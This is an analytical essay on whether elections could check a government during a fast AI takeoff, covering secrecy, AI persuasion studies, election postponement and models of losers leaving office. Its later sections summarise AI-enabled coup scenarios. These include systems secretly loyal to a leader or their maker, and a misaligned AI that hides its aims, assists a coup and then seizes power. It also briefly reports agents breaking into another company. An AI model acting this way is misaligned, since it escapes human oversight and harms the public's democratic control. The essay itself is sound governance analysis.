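| 14 points, as for the average leader in early 2020 | 3 months | 6 weeks | Late September 2028 | 3% |
| 6 points, as after bin Laden's death | 1 month | None | None | 0% |

A crisis at a random point in the term would therefore probably not decide the next election, even if it were as big as the September 2001 attacks. But if a one-point shift in the vote were enough to change the outcome, even an average rally in support for the government could decide an election held within about six months of the crisis.

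If a takeoff ended in December 2027, only a huge crisis at the end would still matter much by November 2028. A rally the size of the one in 2001 would have about 17 points left, and one the size of the Gulf War's would have six or seven.

This calculation assumes a single crisis, but a fast takeoff could bring several in one year. If each produced a 14-point rally with a half-life of three months, and a new crisis came every three months, the total boost after a few crises would vary between about 14 and 28 points. That is always above the 10 points the government needs, so the date of the election would hardly matter.

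Real voters would probably rally less each time, and they might start to ask why the government kept having emergencies. Trump's approval didn't recover during the months of fighting, ceasefires and blockades in 2026. Repeated crises would help the government most if it seemed to handle each one well and voters thought somebody else had caused it.

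## Could secrecy and AI persuasion keep voters from judging the government?

Secrecy could keep voters from judging the government, because they can't punish a decision they haven't heard about. The US government kept the Manhattan Project secret from voters through two national elections. AI persuasion looks less powerful so far. A conversation with an AI system can change political opinions, but most of the change fades within months, so a government would have to reach a large share of voters shortly before the election.

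### Voting during the Manhattan Project

The US Army took charge of the atomic bomb project in the summer of 1942. Voters elected a new Congress that November and re-elected President Franklin Roosevelt in November 1944. They did not learn of the project until 6 August 1945, when his successor, Harry Truman, announced the bombing of Hiroshima. By then it had cost nearly $2 billion and, at its peak, employed about 125,000 people.

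Most members of Congress didn't know they were paying for an atomic bomb, because the money was listed under vague headings in the army's budget. Officials briefed three House leaders in February 1944 and four senators that June, so only seven of the 531 members of Congress officially knew about the bomb when the country voted.

Truman was unusually well placed to find out about the atomic bomb project. As a senator, he led a committee that investigated waste in defence spending, and in 1943 he asked about a huge plant in Washington State. The war secretary, Henry Stimson, asked him to drop the matter, and he did. He heard rumours of a powerful secret weapon but ran for vice president without a proper briefing. He got one on 25 April 1945, thirteen days after Roosevelt died and he became president.

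Secrecy also restrained the opposition. In September 1944, the army's chief of staff, George Marshall, wrote to the Republican candidate, Thomas Dewey, asking him not to reveal that the United States had broken Japanese codes before Pearl Harbor. Dewey could have used this to argue that Roosevelt should have seen the attack coming, but he kept quiet to protect the war effort.

Openness about the atomic bomb might not have changed many votes. In an August 1945 Gallup poll, 85% of Americans approved of its use. The Democrats lost both chambers of Congress at the next national vote, in November 1946, but mainly because of prices, shortages and strikes. Still, secrecy had kept anyone outside the government from objecting before the bombs fell.

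The project took about three years. A takeoff of that length would always include a regular federal election, but voters can't hold the government to account for a project they don't know exists.

### What can voters know about the leading AI project?

Voters know far more about AI in 2026 than they knew about the atomic bomb in 1944. Hundreds of millions of people use the leading companies' products, so they have a rough idea of what AI can do. But a takeoff would depend on the models companies use internally for research, which may be much more capable than the ones they sell.

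Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic is introducing a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones. The rule is voluntary, and two weeks is much shorter than the time between elections. Most voters might not have heard of a model by the time it is helping to build its successor.

Independent evaluators can see some of this work, but they can't always publish what they see. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said that, apart from the redactions it noted, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. By contrast, Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research.

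The two assessments covered different subjects, so they don't establish a trend. But Anthropic's reason for the redactions, that the information could speed up other developers, would apply more strongly during a takeoff. A company could expect more harm from publishing its methods if they made AI improve faster.

METR's assessment came out on 5 November 2026, two days after the midterms. The timing may have been accidental, but it meant that voters had to rely on Anthropic's public risk report from August, which put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the company might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

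Few people would have changed their vote over whether the company called the speed-up less than twofold or roughly twofold. But the uncertainty mattered for judging whether a takeoff might be starting, and METR, the evaluator, saw more of that uncertainty than the public did. One advantage over 1944 is that METR had the right to say when redactions affected its findings, so voters could at least know that something was missing.

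Elected representatives have had trouble getting the missing evidence too. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. The company's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify (White, 2026). Byrne replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026). This was roughly what seven members of Congress got in 1944, although Anthropic isn't a British company and Byrne's committee has less power over it than Congress does.

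Classified work is even harder for voters to follow. Anthropic has offered versions of its models for classified US government networks since 2025, and other companies sell to the same agencies. Voters may learn that a contract exists without learning what the models do or how often they fail. If the government directed the leading AI project, it could keep the research secret too.

### Would the secret come out before the vote?

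An AI project today would be harder for a government to hide than the atomic bomb project was. Employees of private companies can resign and talk to reporters, and large data centres are visible from space and use enormous amounts of electricity. In June 1943, the US Office of Censorship asked newspapers not to mention atomic energy, and nearly all of them complied, but that would be hard to imagine outside a major war.

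People can detect a secret project by noticing what is no longer made public. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. If a leading AI company suddenly stopped releasing products but kept buying chips, its competitors and some journalists would similarly conclude that it was probably working on something secret.

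Secrets can come out when an accident harms outsiders. The public heard about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 partly because the victim was another company. If a system misbehaved only on its developer's own computers, there might be no outside witnesses.

Disclosure laws help, but the government may learn more from them than voters do. California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to send the state's emergency office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law exempts these summaries from public-records requests.

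A leak also has to reach voters in time. Reporters at the New York Times learned before the 2004 presidential election that the National Security Agency was listening to Americans' international calls without warrants. The government asked the paper not to publish, and the paper held the story until December 2005, thirteen months after George W. Bush won re-election. A delay that long could outlast a fast takeoff. In AI 2027, the leak comes when only two months of the takeoff remain.

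In the earlier worked example, the expected penalty was about 2.6 against a gain of 1, assuming that voters would find out. If they find out before the vote with probability q, the expected penalty falls to about 2.6q, so the leader holds back only if q is above 39%. A president who thought a secret had a two-in-three chance of lasting until election day would have no electoral reason to be careful.

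### Whom would voters blame?

Voters who learn that something went wrong still have to decide who was responsible. Powell and Whitten (1993), in *A Cross-National Analysis of Economic Voting*, compared elections in 19 industrial democracies. They found that voters punished governments for a bad economy more consistently where one party clearly held power than where coalition parties or a second chamber shared it.

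Responsibility would be divided similarly if a company built AI under government direction. Suppose officials press a company to finish a system by June, the company cuts its testing short, and the system causes a serious accident. The government can say the company was responsible for testing, and the company can say the contract set the deadline. The government may have classified some of the documents that would settle the argument, and the company may withhold others as trade secrets.

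The Manhattan Project also relied on companies, including DuPont, which built and ran the plutonium plant that Truman had asked about. But the army was clearly in command, so if voters had known about the project, they would have known whom to judge.

Blurred responsibility and secrecy could together remove the electoral threat. If voters put half the blame on the company, the penalty in the example drops to about 1.3, which is still enough to restrain the leader. If there is also a 30% chance that the decision stays secret until the vote, the penalty drops to 0.9, and the leader takes the gain.

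### How well does AI change political opinions?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion. The three experiments included 76,977 UK adults and covered 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 AI models that was trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

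In the average condition, the AI moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that a system using all the most effective methods would move them by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. In one experiment, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

The AI persuaded people mostly with facts, or claims that sounded like facts. Telling a model to provide plenty of information made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade. But accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose, and in the most persuasive conditions about 30% of the AI's claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The false claims may have been a by-product of making so many claims, since telling a model to make up information didn't make it more persuasive.

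People have firmer views about candidates than about most policies, so a test in real election campaigns is more relevant here. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for a candidate before national elections in three countries. The 2,306 participants in the American part first said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

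Chatbots had fairly small effects on Americans. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and a pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. In all three countries, the chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims. About a third of the effect lasted a month, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025).

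Newer models can also be more persuasive than professionals. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, competed with AI to change people's views on British policies. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points more than they did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

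The AI won mostly by writing faster. It produced 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. People could also hardly tell when a persuader was wrong, since their sense of whether it had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

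When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

None of these experiments measured actual votes. Participants had agreed to take part and knew they were in a study, and some were paid, whereas real voters can close the chat window. But Walter Quattrociocchi, one of the experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote*, thinks the results may understate the effect, because people use AI every day and a single short conversation can't show the effect of that use.

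### How many votes could it win?

A rough estimate of the national effect is the share of voters who have a persuasive conversation, times the average change in their vote, times the share of that change that remains on election day.

In a May survey of 1,892 registered voters, about 15% said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates in 2026, and 58% said they were very unlikely to (*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 2026). But 62% planned to use Google Search, which puts AI summaries above some of its results.

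In the table, one point on the experiments' preference scale counts as one percentage point of the vote, and every chatbot pushes everyone the same way. Both assumptions probably exaggerate the effect.

| Voters reached | Average change | When | Change in national vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3 points, about the US result | Just before the vote | 0.5 points |
| 15% | 3 points | Ten months before | 0.1 points |
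| 60% | 3 points | Just before the vote | 1.8 points |
| 60% | 10 points, as for opposition voters in Canada and Poland | Just before the vote | 6 points |
| 60% | 10 points | Ten months before | 0.9 points |

If people used AI as they did in 2026, the gain would decide only a very close election. Undecided voters, whose votes were most open to change, were also hard to reach, since only 9% of them planned to use a chatbot. In the 60% rows, most people discuss politics with AI, which could happen by 2028, particularly if a takeoff put capable assistants into most people's daily lives.

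### What happens when a government controls the media?

Russia's 1999 parliamentary election gives some idea of how much near-total control of information can help a government. NTV was then the only national television channel independent of the government, and about a quarter of the population couldn't receive it. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) compared otherwise similar places with and without the signal. Access to NTV lowered the government party's share of the vote by 8.9 percentage points and raised the combined share of the main opposition parties by 6.3. Gazprom, the state-controlled gas company, took over the channel in 2001.

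That is larger than any number in the table, and it measures votes. But the government party was only a few months old, and few Russians had settled party loyalties. Americans who have voted for the same party for decades would be harder to persuade.

People can also avoid biased news if they have an alternative. In *Partisan Control, Media Bias, and Viewer Responses* (2012), Durante and Knight studied Italy after Silvio Berlusconi's coalition won power in 2001. News on the main public channel moved to the right, and some left-leaning viewers switched to another public channel that the left still influenced.

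One government's bribes show how much it valued favourable coverage. In the 1990s, Peru's intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, bribed judges, politicians and television owners and kept records. McMillan and Zoido (2004), in *How to Subvert Democracy*, found that he paid television owners about 100 times what he paid judges and politicians. He did not bribe Canal N, a small cable channel, which broadcast a video of him bribing a congressman in September 2000. President Alberto Fujimori fell from power within about ten weeks, but he had already won another term that May.

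### Could a government gain the same advantage through AI?

On current evidence, having the best AI wouldn't give a government much of an advantage in persuasion. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times more training compute would add 1.6 points of persuasion, and a hundred times more would add 3.2. They also made a small model that anyone can download as persuasive as GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model, by adding a second model to pick its most persuasive reply, and an opposition party could do the same.

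It is much less clear whether this would hold for superhuman AI. If AI persuades mainly by supplying more information, the limit may be how much people are willing to read, which a smarter system can't change much. But a smarter system might find better methods, such as earning someone's trust over months of helping with their work. The fall from 12.9 points to 1.9 followed a single conversation and may be a poor guide to the effects of daily ones.

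Influence over the chatbots that voters already use would help a government more than a better model, which would still have to reach people. The government could require chatbots to avoid a subject or describe its record favourably. China's 2023 rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values".

US officials have tried milder forms of pressure. In July 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order covered only government purchases, but companies tend to build their government and private products from the same models. That month, Missouri's attorney general demanded information from four technology companies because their chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Neither action shows that chatbots became more favorable to Trump, but both give companies a reason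 to worry about how their products describe him.

Company owners can slant a chatbot's answers without a government order. In February 2025, somebody at xAI instructed its chatbot, Grok, to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Users soon found the instruction, and the company removed it. A subtler change made during training might last longer because users would have no written instruction to find.

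Regular testing could catch some of this. During the 2024 campaign, MIT researchers asked a dozen models 12,000 election questions almost daily and collected more than 16 million answers (Kulp, 2025, *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*). Such data would reveal a sudden change in how models described a candidate, though news events can also cause such changes. The models also answered differently when users mentioned their party or ethnicity, so testers would have to imitate many kinds of voter.

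The government would gain a third advantage from watching the opposition. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, an online essay, argues that surveillance used to be limited by the staff needed to process what it collected. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 employees and more than 170,000 informants for a population of 16 million. With AI, a government could read every intercepted message with a much smaller staff.

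Surveillance would probably help a government more by harming its opponents than by tailoring messages to voters. In the 2025 experiments, giving models personal information about participants made them more persuasive by less than half a point. Knowing a rival's plans, donors or private embarrassments could help far more. An incumbent may win even if an attempt at such spying is exposed before the election. In June 1972, police caught burglars working for Richard Nixon's campaign at the Democratic Party's headquarters, and newspapers connected them to the campaign before the November election. Nixon still won 49 states and did not resign until August 1974.

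### Why persuasion might fail

Election campaigns have had little success in changing votes. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments on advertising, phone calls, letters and visits. Its best estimate of the average effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Some contact months before the vote did persuade people, but the effect had usually disappeared by election day.

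Part of the reason is that a voter who hears one side's case usually hears the other's too, and competition between AI companies could keep it that way. The danger is greatest if a takeoff leaves one project so far ahead that everyone uses its products. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every party had equal access to them, the supplier could still decide which positions its models would generate arguments for.

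Voters are also suspicious of AI. In the May survey, 14% thought AI tools gave more accurate information about candidates than the candidates did, while 36% trusted the candidates more and another 36% thought neither was accurate. A chatbot that praised the government would make many voters more suspicious.

AI could also make voters better at judging the government. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026) describes a Baltimore voter who spent an hour researching his ballot with Claude, down from 20 hours last time, and checked some of its links. David Rand, who worked on the 2025 persuasion experiments, uploaded an hour-long video of a school board debate and asked an AI which candidates best matched his values. Before chatbots could search the web, a voting-advice website needed staff to collect each party's positions in advance. *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen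 deliberation in party primary elections* predicts that AI will ease this bottleneck.

Chatbots make mistakes and tend to repeat users' views back to them. Campaigns have also begun to publish material in formats that chatbots are more likely to draw on, such as bullet points, and a government has more staff to do this than most challengers. AI looks more useful to journalists. A reporter with AI could search thousands of contracts, budget lines and court filings in an afternoon, and might well have spotted $2 billion of unexplained army spending.

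But AI can only search information it has access to. A voter who asked a chatbot on 2 November 2026 how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic would probably have got the answer the company gave in August, because METR's assessment did not come out until three days later.

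## Could a government postpone the election or refuse to leave?

A US president could not lawfully stay in office by postponing an election, because the term ends on a fixed date even if no election has been held. Some other democracies allow delays long enough to outlast a fast takeoff. A leader who refuses to leave after a defeat needs help from soldiers, officials and judges. In established democracies, these people have usually refused to help, but a leader with advanced AI might no longer need them.

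### Who can postpone a US election?

Only Congress can move the date of a presidential election, which it set in 1845 as the Tuesday after the first Monday in November. None of the more than 100 laws that give the president special powers in an emergency allows a president to postpone or cancel the vote, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Postponing Federal Elections and the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020). Even Congress couldn't delay elections indefinitely, because the Constitution requires a new House every second year, according to the National Constitution Center's *Does the Constitution allow for a delayed presidential election*. From January 2027, a president who wanted a delay would need a Democratic Congress to approve it.

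Delaying the election wouldn't extend the president's term, which ends at noon on 20 January under the Twentieth Amendment. Only another amendment could change that. If nobody voted in November 2028, the House would have no members after their terms ended on 3 January 2029, so there would be no Speaker to take over as acting president. The job would pass to the president pro tempore of the Senate, whom the senators choose. Two-thirds of the senators would still be in office, and after the 2026 midterms most of those will be Democrats. So if a Republican president somehow cancelled the 2028 election, a Democrat would probably become acting president.

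A president's allies might have more success in the states. The Constitution lets each state legislature decide how to appoint the electors who formally choose the president, and until the mid-1800s many legislatures picked them without a popular vote. A legislature could do so again if it decided an election was impossible. Congress made this harder in 2022 by requiring states to appoint electors under laws passed before election day. A legislature could still change its law in advance, but voters would see the change, and it would apply only to that state.

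The United States has never moved a presidential election because of a war or disaster. It voted on schedule in November 1864, during the Civil War, although Congress counted no votes from the Confederate states. That August, Abraham Lincoln expected to lose and wrote a private note promising to work with the president-elect to save the Union before the inauguration, because he thought his successor could not save it afterwards. Union troops then captured Atlanta, and Lincoln won with 55% of the vote. The country also voted on schedule in 1944, with millions of soldiers overseas.

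Lincoln intended to accept defeat if he lost, but also to settle the election's main issue in the four months that then passed before a new president took office. A president who lost during a takeoff could make the same plan.

### How do other democracies handle it?

| Country | Who can delay a national election | When | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Congress, by law | At any time | The president still leaves on 20 January |
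| Britain | Parliament, by law, with the consent of the House of Lords | At any time | As long as the law says |
| Canada | Parliament, unless more than a third of the House of Commons votes against | Real or feared war, invasion or insurrection | The constitution sets no limit |
| Ukraine | Parliament, by approving martial law | During martial law | Usually 90 days at a time, renewable |

Britain went almost ten years without a general election, from November 1935 to July 1945. Parliament's five-year term was due to end in November 1940, when German bombers were attacking London every night. The home secretary, Herbert Morrison, introduced a bill to extend the term by one year and told MPs that any further extension would need a new bill. Parliament had set a precedent by extending its own term during the First World War.

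Hansard (1940), the official record of Parliament, gives the practical reasons for postponing the election. The electoral register was out of date because so many people had left the cities, and the blackout made it hard to hold meetings. One London MP, Percy Harris, had constituents in Wales, Orkney and even Iceland. He supported the bill but warned that people would resent MPs for voting themselves another year in their jobs. The main parties had also agreed not to fight by-elections, so new members were arriving in Parliament without a real contest.

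Britain's delay did little damage to democracy, for reasons that might not apply in a takeoff. All the main parties were in the government, so the delay didn't help any of them keep the others out of power. Parliament could still remove the prime minister, as it had effectively done to Neville Chamberlain in May 1940. Parliament also had to vote every year to renew the delay, which was a good safeguard in a six-year war, but a takeoff might be over before the first renewal.

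Canada's rule protects the opposition better. The constitution limits a House of Commons to five years, and only war, invasion or insurrection, "real or apprehended", justifies an extension. In the current House, 115 of the 343 members could block an extension by voting against it. The Department of Justice Canada's *Section 4* adds that the government can't use the notwithstanding clause, which lets legislatures override some constitutional rights, to avoid these limits. But an ordinary law sets the usual four-year election date, so a government with a simple majority could probably change that law and give itself a fifth year. It might also argue that a foreign AI project amounted to an apprehended war.

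Ukraine has the longest current election delay. Its law bars national elections under martial law, which has been in force since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Volodymyr Zelensky's five-year term would otherwise have ended in May 2024. On 26 October 2026, parliament extended martial law again, until 29 January 2027 (Kostenko 2026, *Рада продовжила воєнний стан та мобілізацію ще на 90 днів*). Everyone in Ukraine can see the reason for the delay, but in a takeoff the government might rely on secret evidence to justify one.

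COVID-19 tested many countries' rules at once. International IDEA's *Global Overview of COVID-19 Impact on Elections* (2020, updated until February 2022) found that at least 80 countries and territories postponed votes over two years, including at least 42 that postponed national elections or referendums. By the end of that period, at least 65 of the 80 had held postponed votes, including at least 33 that held national ones. At least 160 countries and territories also went ahead with some votes despite the pandemic.

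Most of these governments were evidently not using the pandemic to abolish elections. New Zealand delayed its general election by four weeks and Poland its presidential election by seven. But Hong Kong's government delayed its legislative election by more than 15 months, and in the meantime Beijing changed the rules so that only candidates approved as "patriots" could stand. Ethiopia's ten-month delay added to a dispute with the Tigray region, which held its own election in September 2020, two months before war broke out there.

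Even a delay made in good faith could matter a great deal in a takeoff. At the pace AI 2027 describes for September 2027, New Zealand's four-week delay would contain four years of algorithmic progress. Hong Kong's 15-month delay would cover the scenario's entire takeoff. A crisis serious enough to justify postponement might also rally the public behind the government, which could then face the least resistance to a delay just when it had the most reason to want one.

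### Why do losers usually leave?

Peaceful transfers of power are historically unusual. As of 2008, 68 countries, including China and Russia, had never had one between parties after an election, according to *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states* (Przeworski, 2014), which draws on about 3,000 elections since 1788. The first transfer is the hardest. Countries took nine elections on average to reach it, but only 3.4 more to reach the second and 2.3 more to reach the third.

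Leaders are more willing to leave if they expect to survive defeat. A Polish communist reformer told Przeworski that what mattered was not whether his party would lose an election but "what we would lose." A party that expects its opponents to jail its leaders has much more reason to fight to stay in power than one that expects four years in opposition. Each peaceful transfer makes the next one less frightening. In Przeworski's data, no country's elections broke down after more than six changes of government, or nine if Vichy France counts as a breakdown.

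The United States passed that number long ago, which is a good reason to expect the next transfer to happen too. But that record comes from a time when anyone who wanted to seize power needed help from many people. Donald Trump didn't get enough help when he tried to overturn his 2020 defeat. Georgia's secretary of state refused to "find" the votes he asked for. Judges he had appointed ruled against him, and his vice president, Mike Pence, declined to block the count in Congress. A crowd of Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol on 6 January 2021, but Congress finished counting within a day, and Joe Biden took office on time.

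### The self-enforcing election

No outside authority can make a national government hold an election or obey the result. In a self-enforcing election, the losers give up power because resisting would leave them worse off. Adam Przeworski proposed in 1991 that losers who have a good enough chance of winning next time would rather wait than fight, so democracy can survive even if nobody has any special respect for it.

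Fearon (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, writes the idea as a simple model in which two parties can either take turns through elections or fight for permanent control. The model becomes more useful here if it starts just after one party has lost and includes a penalty for a failed attempt to keep power. The loser then leaves if

V × δp/(1 − δ) ≥ V × q(1 − α)/(1 − δ) − (1 − q)F

The left side is the value of accepting defeat. V is the value of governing for one term, p is the loser's chance of winning each later election, and δ is how much a term is worth compared with the one before it. The right side is the value of resisting, where q is the chance that resistance succeeds, α is the share of V that the fighting destroys, and F is the penalty for failure, such as prison.

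Suppose V = 1, δ = 0.8, p = 0.5, α = 0.3 and F = 2. Leaving is worth 2. Resisting with a 10% chance of success is worth 0.35 minus an expected penalty of 1.8, or about −1.5, so the loser leaves. Resisting would be better than leaving only if its chance of success were above 73%.

A president who can't run again has less to gain by waiting. If p is zero, resisting is worthwhile at any chance of success above 36%, and only the penalty deters it in the model. In practice, the prospect of a safe and comfortable retirement also makes leaving more attractive. The president's party may still expect to win future elections, so it has a stronger reason than the president to insist on a handover.

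### What do elections add?

The threat of losing a fight could restrain a government even without elections. Fearon points out that in Przeworski's model, the parties might as well toss a coin to decide who governs, and he argues that countries hold elections because elections help people act together.

In Fearon's model, a ruler decides how much of a budget to keep and how much to give to citizens. Citizens can remove the ruler if enough of them protest, but protesting is a burden, and each citizen sees only their own share of the money. A citizen who gets nothing can't tell whether everyone else has been cheated too. If small protests go unnoticed, the only peaceful outcome is that the ruler keeps everything.

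An election helps citizens coordinate protests in two ways. The result shows everyone how many people are dissatisfied, and because the date is known in advance, everyone notices at once if the government cancels the vote or ignores the outcome. People who would never have protested alone then know that others are angry about the same thing. *Elections, Protest, and Alternation of Power* (Little, Tucker and LaGatta, 2013) similarly concludes that leaders can be made to comply if citizens know enough about one another's views to coordinate.

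This makes openly cancelling an election one of the riskiest things a government could do. Gradual changes are safer for the government, and Fearon considers the arrangement most vulnerable to them. A government can prosecute one opponent, pressure a television station or pack an electoral commission, and no single step is shocking enough to start a mass protest.

Another condition in the model is that citizens protest only if they gain at least as much from an honest government as they lose by protesting. With δ = 0.8, each citizen's benefit per term has to be at least a quarter of that loss. If AI surveillance made the loss ten times as large, the minimum benefit would also be ten times as large.

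Fearon also assumes that a large enough crowd always wins. This has been reasonable because rulers need soldiers who will fire on the crowd and workers who will keep the country running. Przeworski, in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, describes voting as "flexing muscles". The losers can estimate from the vote count how many people they would have to fight, but the count is a weaker guide to who would win "when the ability to wage war becomes professionalized and technical." An army of machines would be the extreme case, since its strength would not depend on how many people supported it.

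### How could AI change the loser's choice?

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that rulers, including dictators, have always depended on other people, and that advanced AI could end this dependence. Soldiers can refuse to attack civilians, and civil servants can delay an order, resign or tell a journalist. If AI systems loyal to one leader did those jobs, that leader could seize power with very few human supporters, even in an established democracy.

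A leader might get such systems without planning a coup. The president lawfully commands the armed forces, so asking for military AI that obeys the president sounds reasonable. But its designers may never have decided whether it should follow the president or the law when the two conflict. A war scare would leave them less time to decide.

The leader of an AI company could pose a related threat by building systems that secretly favour their maker. The winner of an election could then take office as usual and still not control the government's AI. Forethought also worries about a few officials or executives having sole use of the most capable systems, because no one else could then match their planning or tell how far ahead they were.

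In the model, AI would mainly raise q, the chance that resistance succeeds. But it could also lower the chance of success needed to make resistance worthwhile. A quick seizure of power might destroy less, particularly if AI kept the economy running through a strike, so α would fall. Control of a government with superintelligent AI would be worth more, so V would rise. Losers might also expect the winners to use AI to stay in power permanently, so p would fall. The table applies these changes to the invented numbers above.

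| Change | Chance of success above which resisting pays |
|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 73% |
| Fighting destroys 10% of the value of power, not 30% | 62% |
| Governing is worth ten times as much | 59% |
| The loser's chance of winning each later election falls to 10% | 44% |
| All three | 13% |

The fall in p is the most important of the three changes, and it is a danger whichever side holds office. An honest president might refuse to hand superintelligent AI to an opponent who they believed would never give it back. In a related abstract, Fearon argues that a faction that controls the army may prefer to fight rather than step down, and that a real chance of returning to office can make it willing to leave again. A law that kept any government from using AI for party advantage would therefore also make it safer to lose an election.

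The other two numbers have less predictable effects. Lowering δ to 0.4 barely changes the starting figure, because later terms become less valuable whether the loser leaves or fights. AI could help a new government punish a failed coup, which would raise F and discourage resistance. But if the new government seemed likely to punish its predecessors even after they left peacefully, leaving would look worse too.

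A higher q would also weaken a future election's restraint on the government before the vote, because it would lower s, the chance that the vote still decides who governs.

### Could a leader really do without people?

A government probably couldn't do either by November 2028, even after a takeoff that ended in December 2027. Forethought's argument requires AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and most of its scenarios also require armed forces or government departments to rely on that AI. Armies are cautious about new weapons, and replacing soldiers would require factories to build large numbers of robots. Forethought replies that a military race could speed up adoption and that a coup wouldn't require a fully automated army. The risk is more serious for the elections of 2032 and later, when a government would have had several years to adopt the technology.

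AI could replace office workers much sooner than soldiers. An agency could replace staff with software in months, removing people who might have objected to an unlawful order. But a president who had replaced only civil servants would still need the help of human soldiers and police to stay in the White House after losing an election.

Competition between companies also makes a seizure of power harder. If several companies have similar AI, the courts, Congress and the state governments can use one company's systems to check on another's. This protection could weaken in a takeoff, when a lead of a few months might mean a huge difference in ability. It would almost disappear if the government merged the leading projects, as the president does in the slower ending of AI 2027. Rival countries offer less protection. China could deter an American attack, but it would have little power to make an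 American president leave office.

The way the United States runs elections is a better safeguard. The Congressional Research Service's *Postponement and Rescheduling of Elections to Federal Office* explains that the states have primary authority over federal elections, subject to Congress. Thousands of local offices do most of the work of running them, and no national body counts the votes, so a president has no such body to take over. This protects the count much more than the handover, though, because even if all fifty states counted honestly and everyone knew who had won, the result wouldn't remove a president who had the army's support.

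AI systems could also refuse to take part. Forethought recommends training them to follow the law and not to serve one party, buying military AI from several suppliers, and dividing control of it so that nobody can command enough to stage a coup. If done well, these measures could make a seizure of power harder than it is today, because thousands of copies of a well-trained system would all refuse an order that a frightened or ambitious human officer might obey.

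This plan's weakness is that somebody has to decide what is lawful. In a disputed election, two people may claim to be president, each with lawyers to defend the claim. US law is very clear on one point, which is that the incumbent's authority ends at noon on 20 January. A system could be trained to stop taking the incumbent's orders at that moment unless Congress had certified their re-election. It would be much harder to write a rule for a president who stayed within the letter of the law while making a fair election impossible.

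A government may not want AI that refuses its orders. Officials could interpret NSPM-11's demand for controllable systems as requiring AI either to stay within the law or to do what the president wants.

Finally, a leader would have to trust the AI. Developers can't yet reliably tell whether a system has hidden aims, and Forethought notes that a misaligned system might help with a coup and then take power for itself. A sensible leader would see this risk as a reason to leave office, but leaders who try to stay in power are not always sensible, and a system hiding its aims might assure them that everything was under control.

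### Might elections continue but matter less?

A government with powerful AI might not need to cancel elections. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Hadshar and her co-authors, describes a scenario in which a head of state puts all advanced AI under a new agency and becomes the only person with full access to it. The ruling party keeps winning elections by large margins because its messages and its legal and political strategy are much better than the opposition's. The government prosecutes its opponents selectively, and by the time the leader dissolves the legislature, hardly anyone can object.

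The persuasion experiments so far provide little evidence that AI could produce landslides through messaging alone. Selective prosecution seems more plausible. Governments have many legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, they could audit every opposition donor's taxes or investigate every minor breach of campaign law, and each case might be legal.

Elections could also matter less if the government no longer needed voters for anything else. Most governments need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, which gives them a reason to keep people reasonably content between elections. Forethought compares AI revenue to oil revenue, which lets a government pay its bills without taxing the public. People could still vote, but they could no longer threaten a strike or a tax revolt if the government ignored their votes.

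This kind of decline would be slower than a coup, and courts and opposition parties would have more chances to resist it. It would also be harder to recognise. Nobody could point to the day when elections stopped working, so the public would lack the clear signal that Fearon's model relies on.

### Would voters punish their own side?

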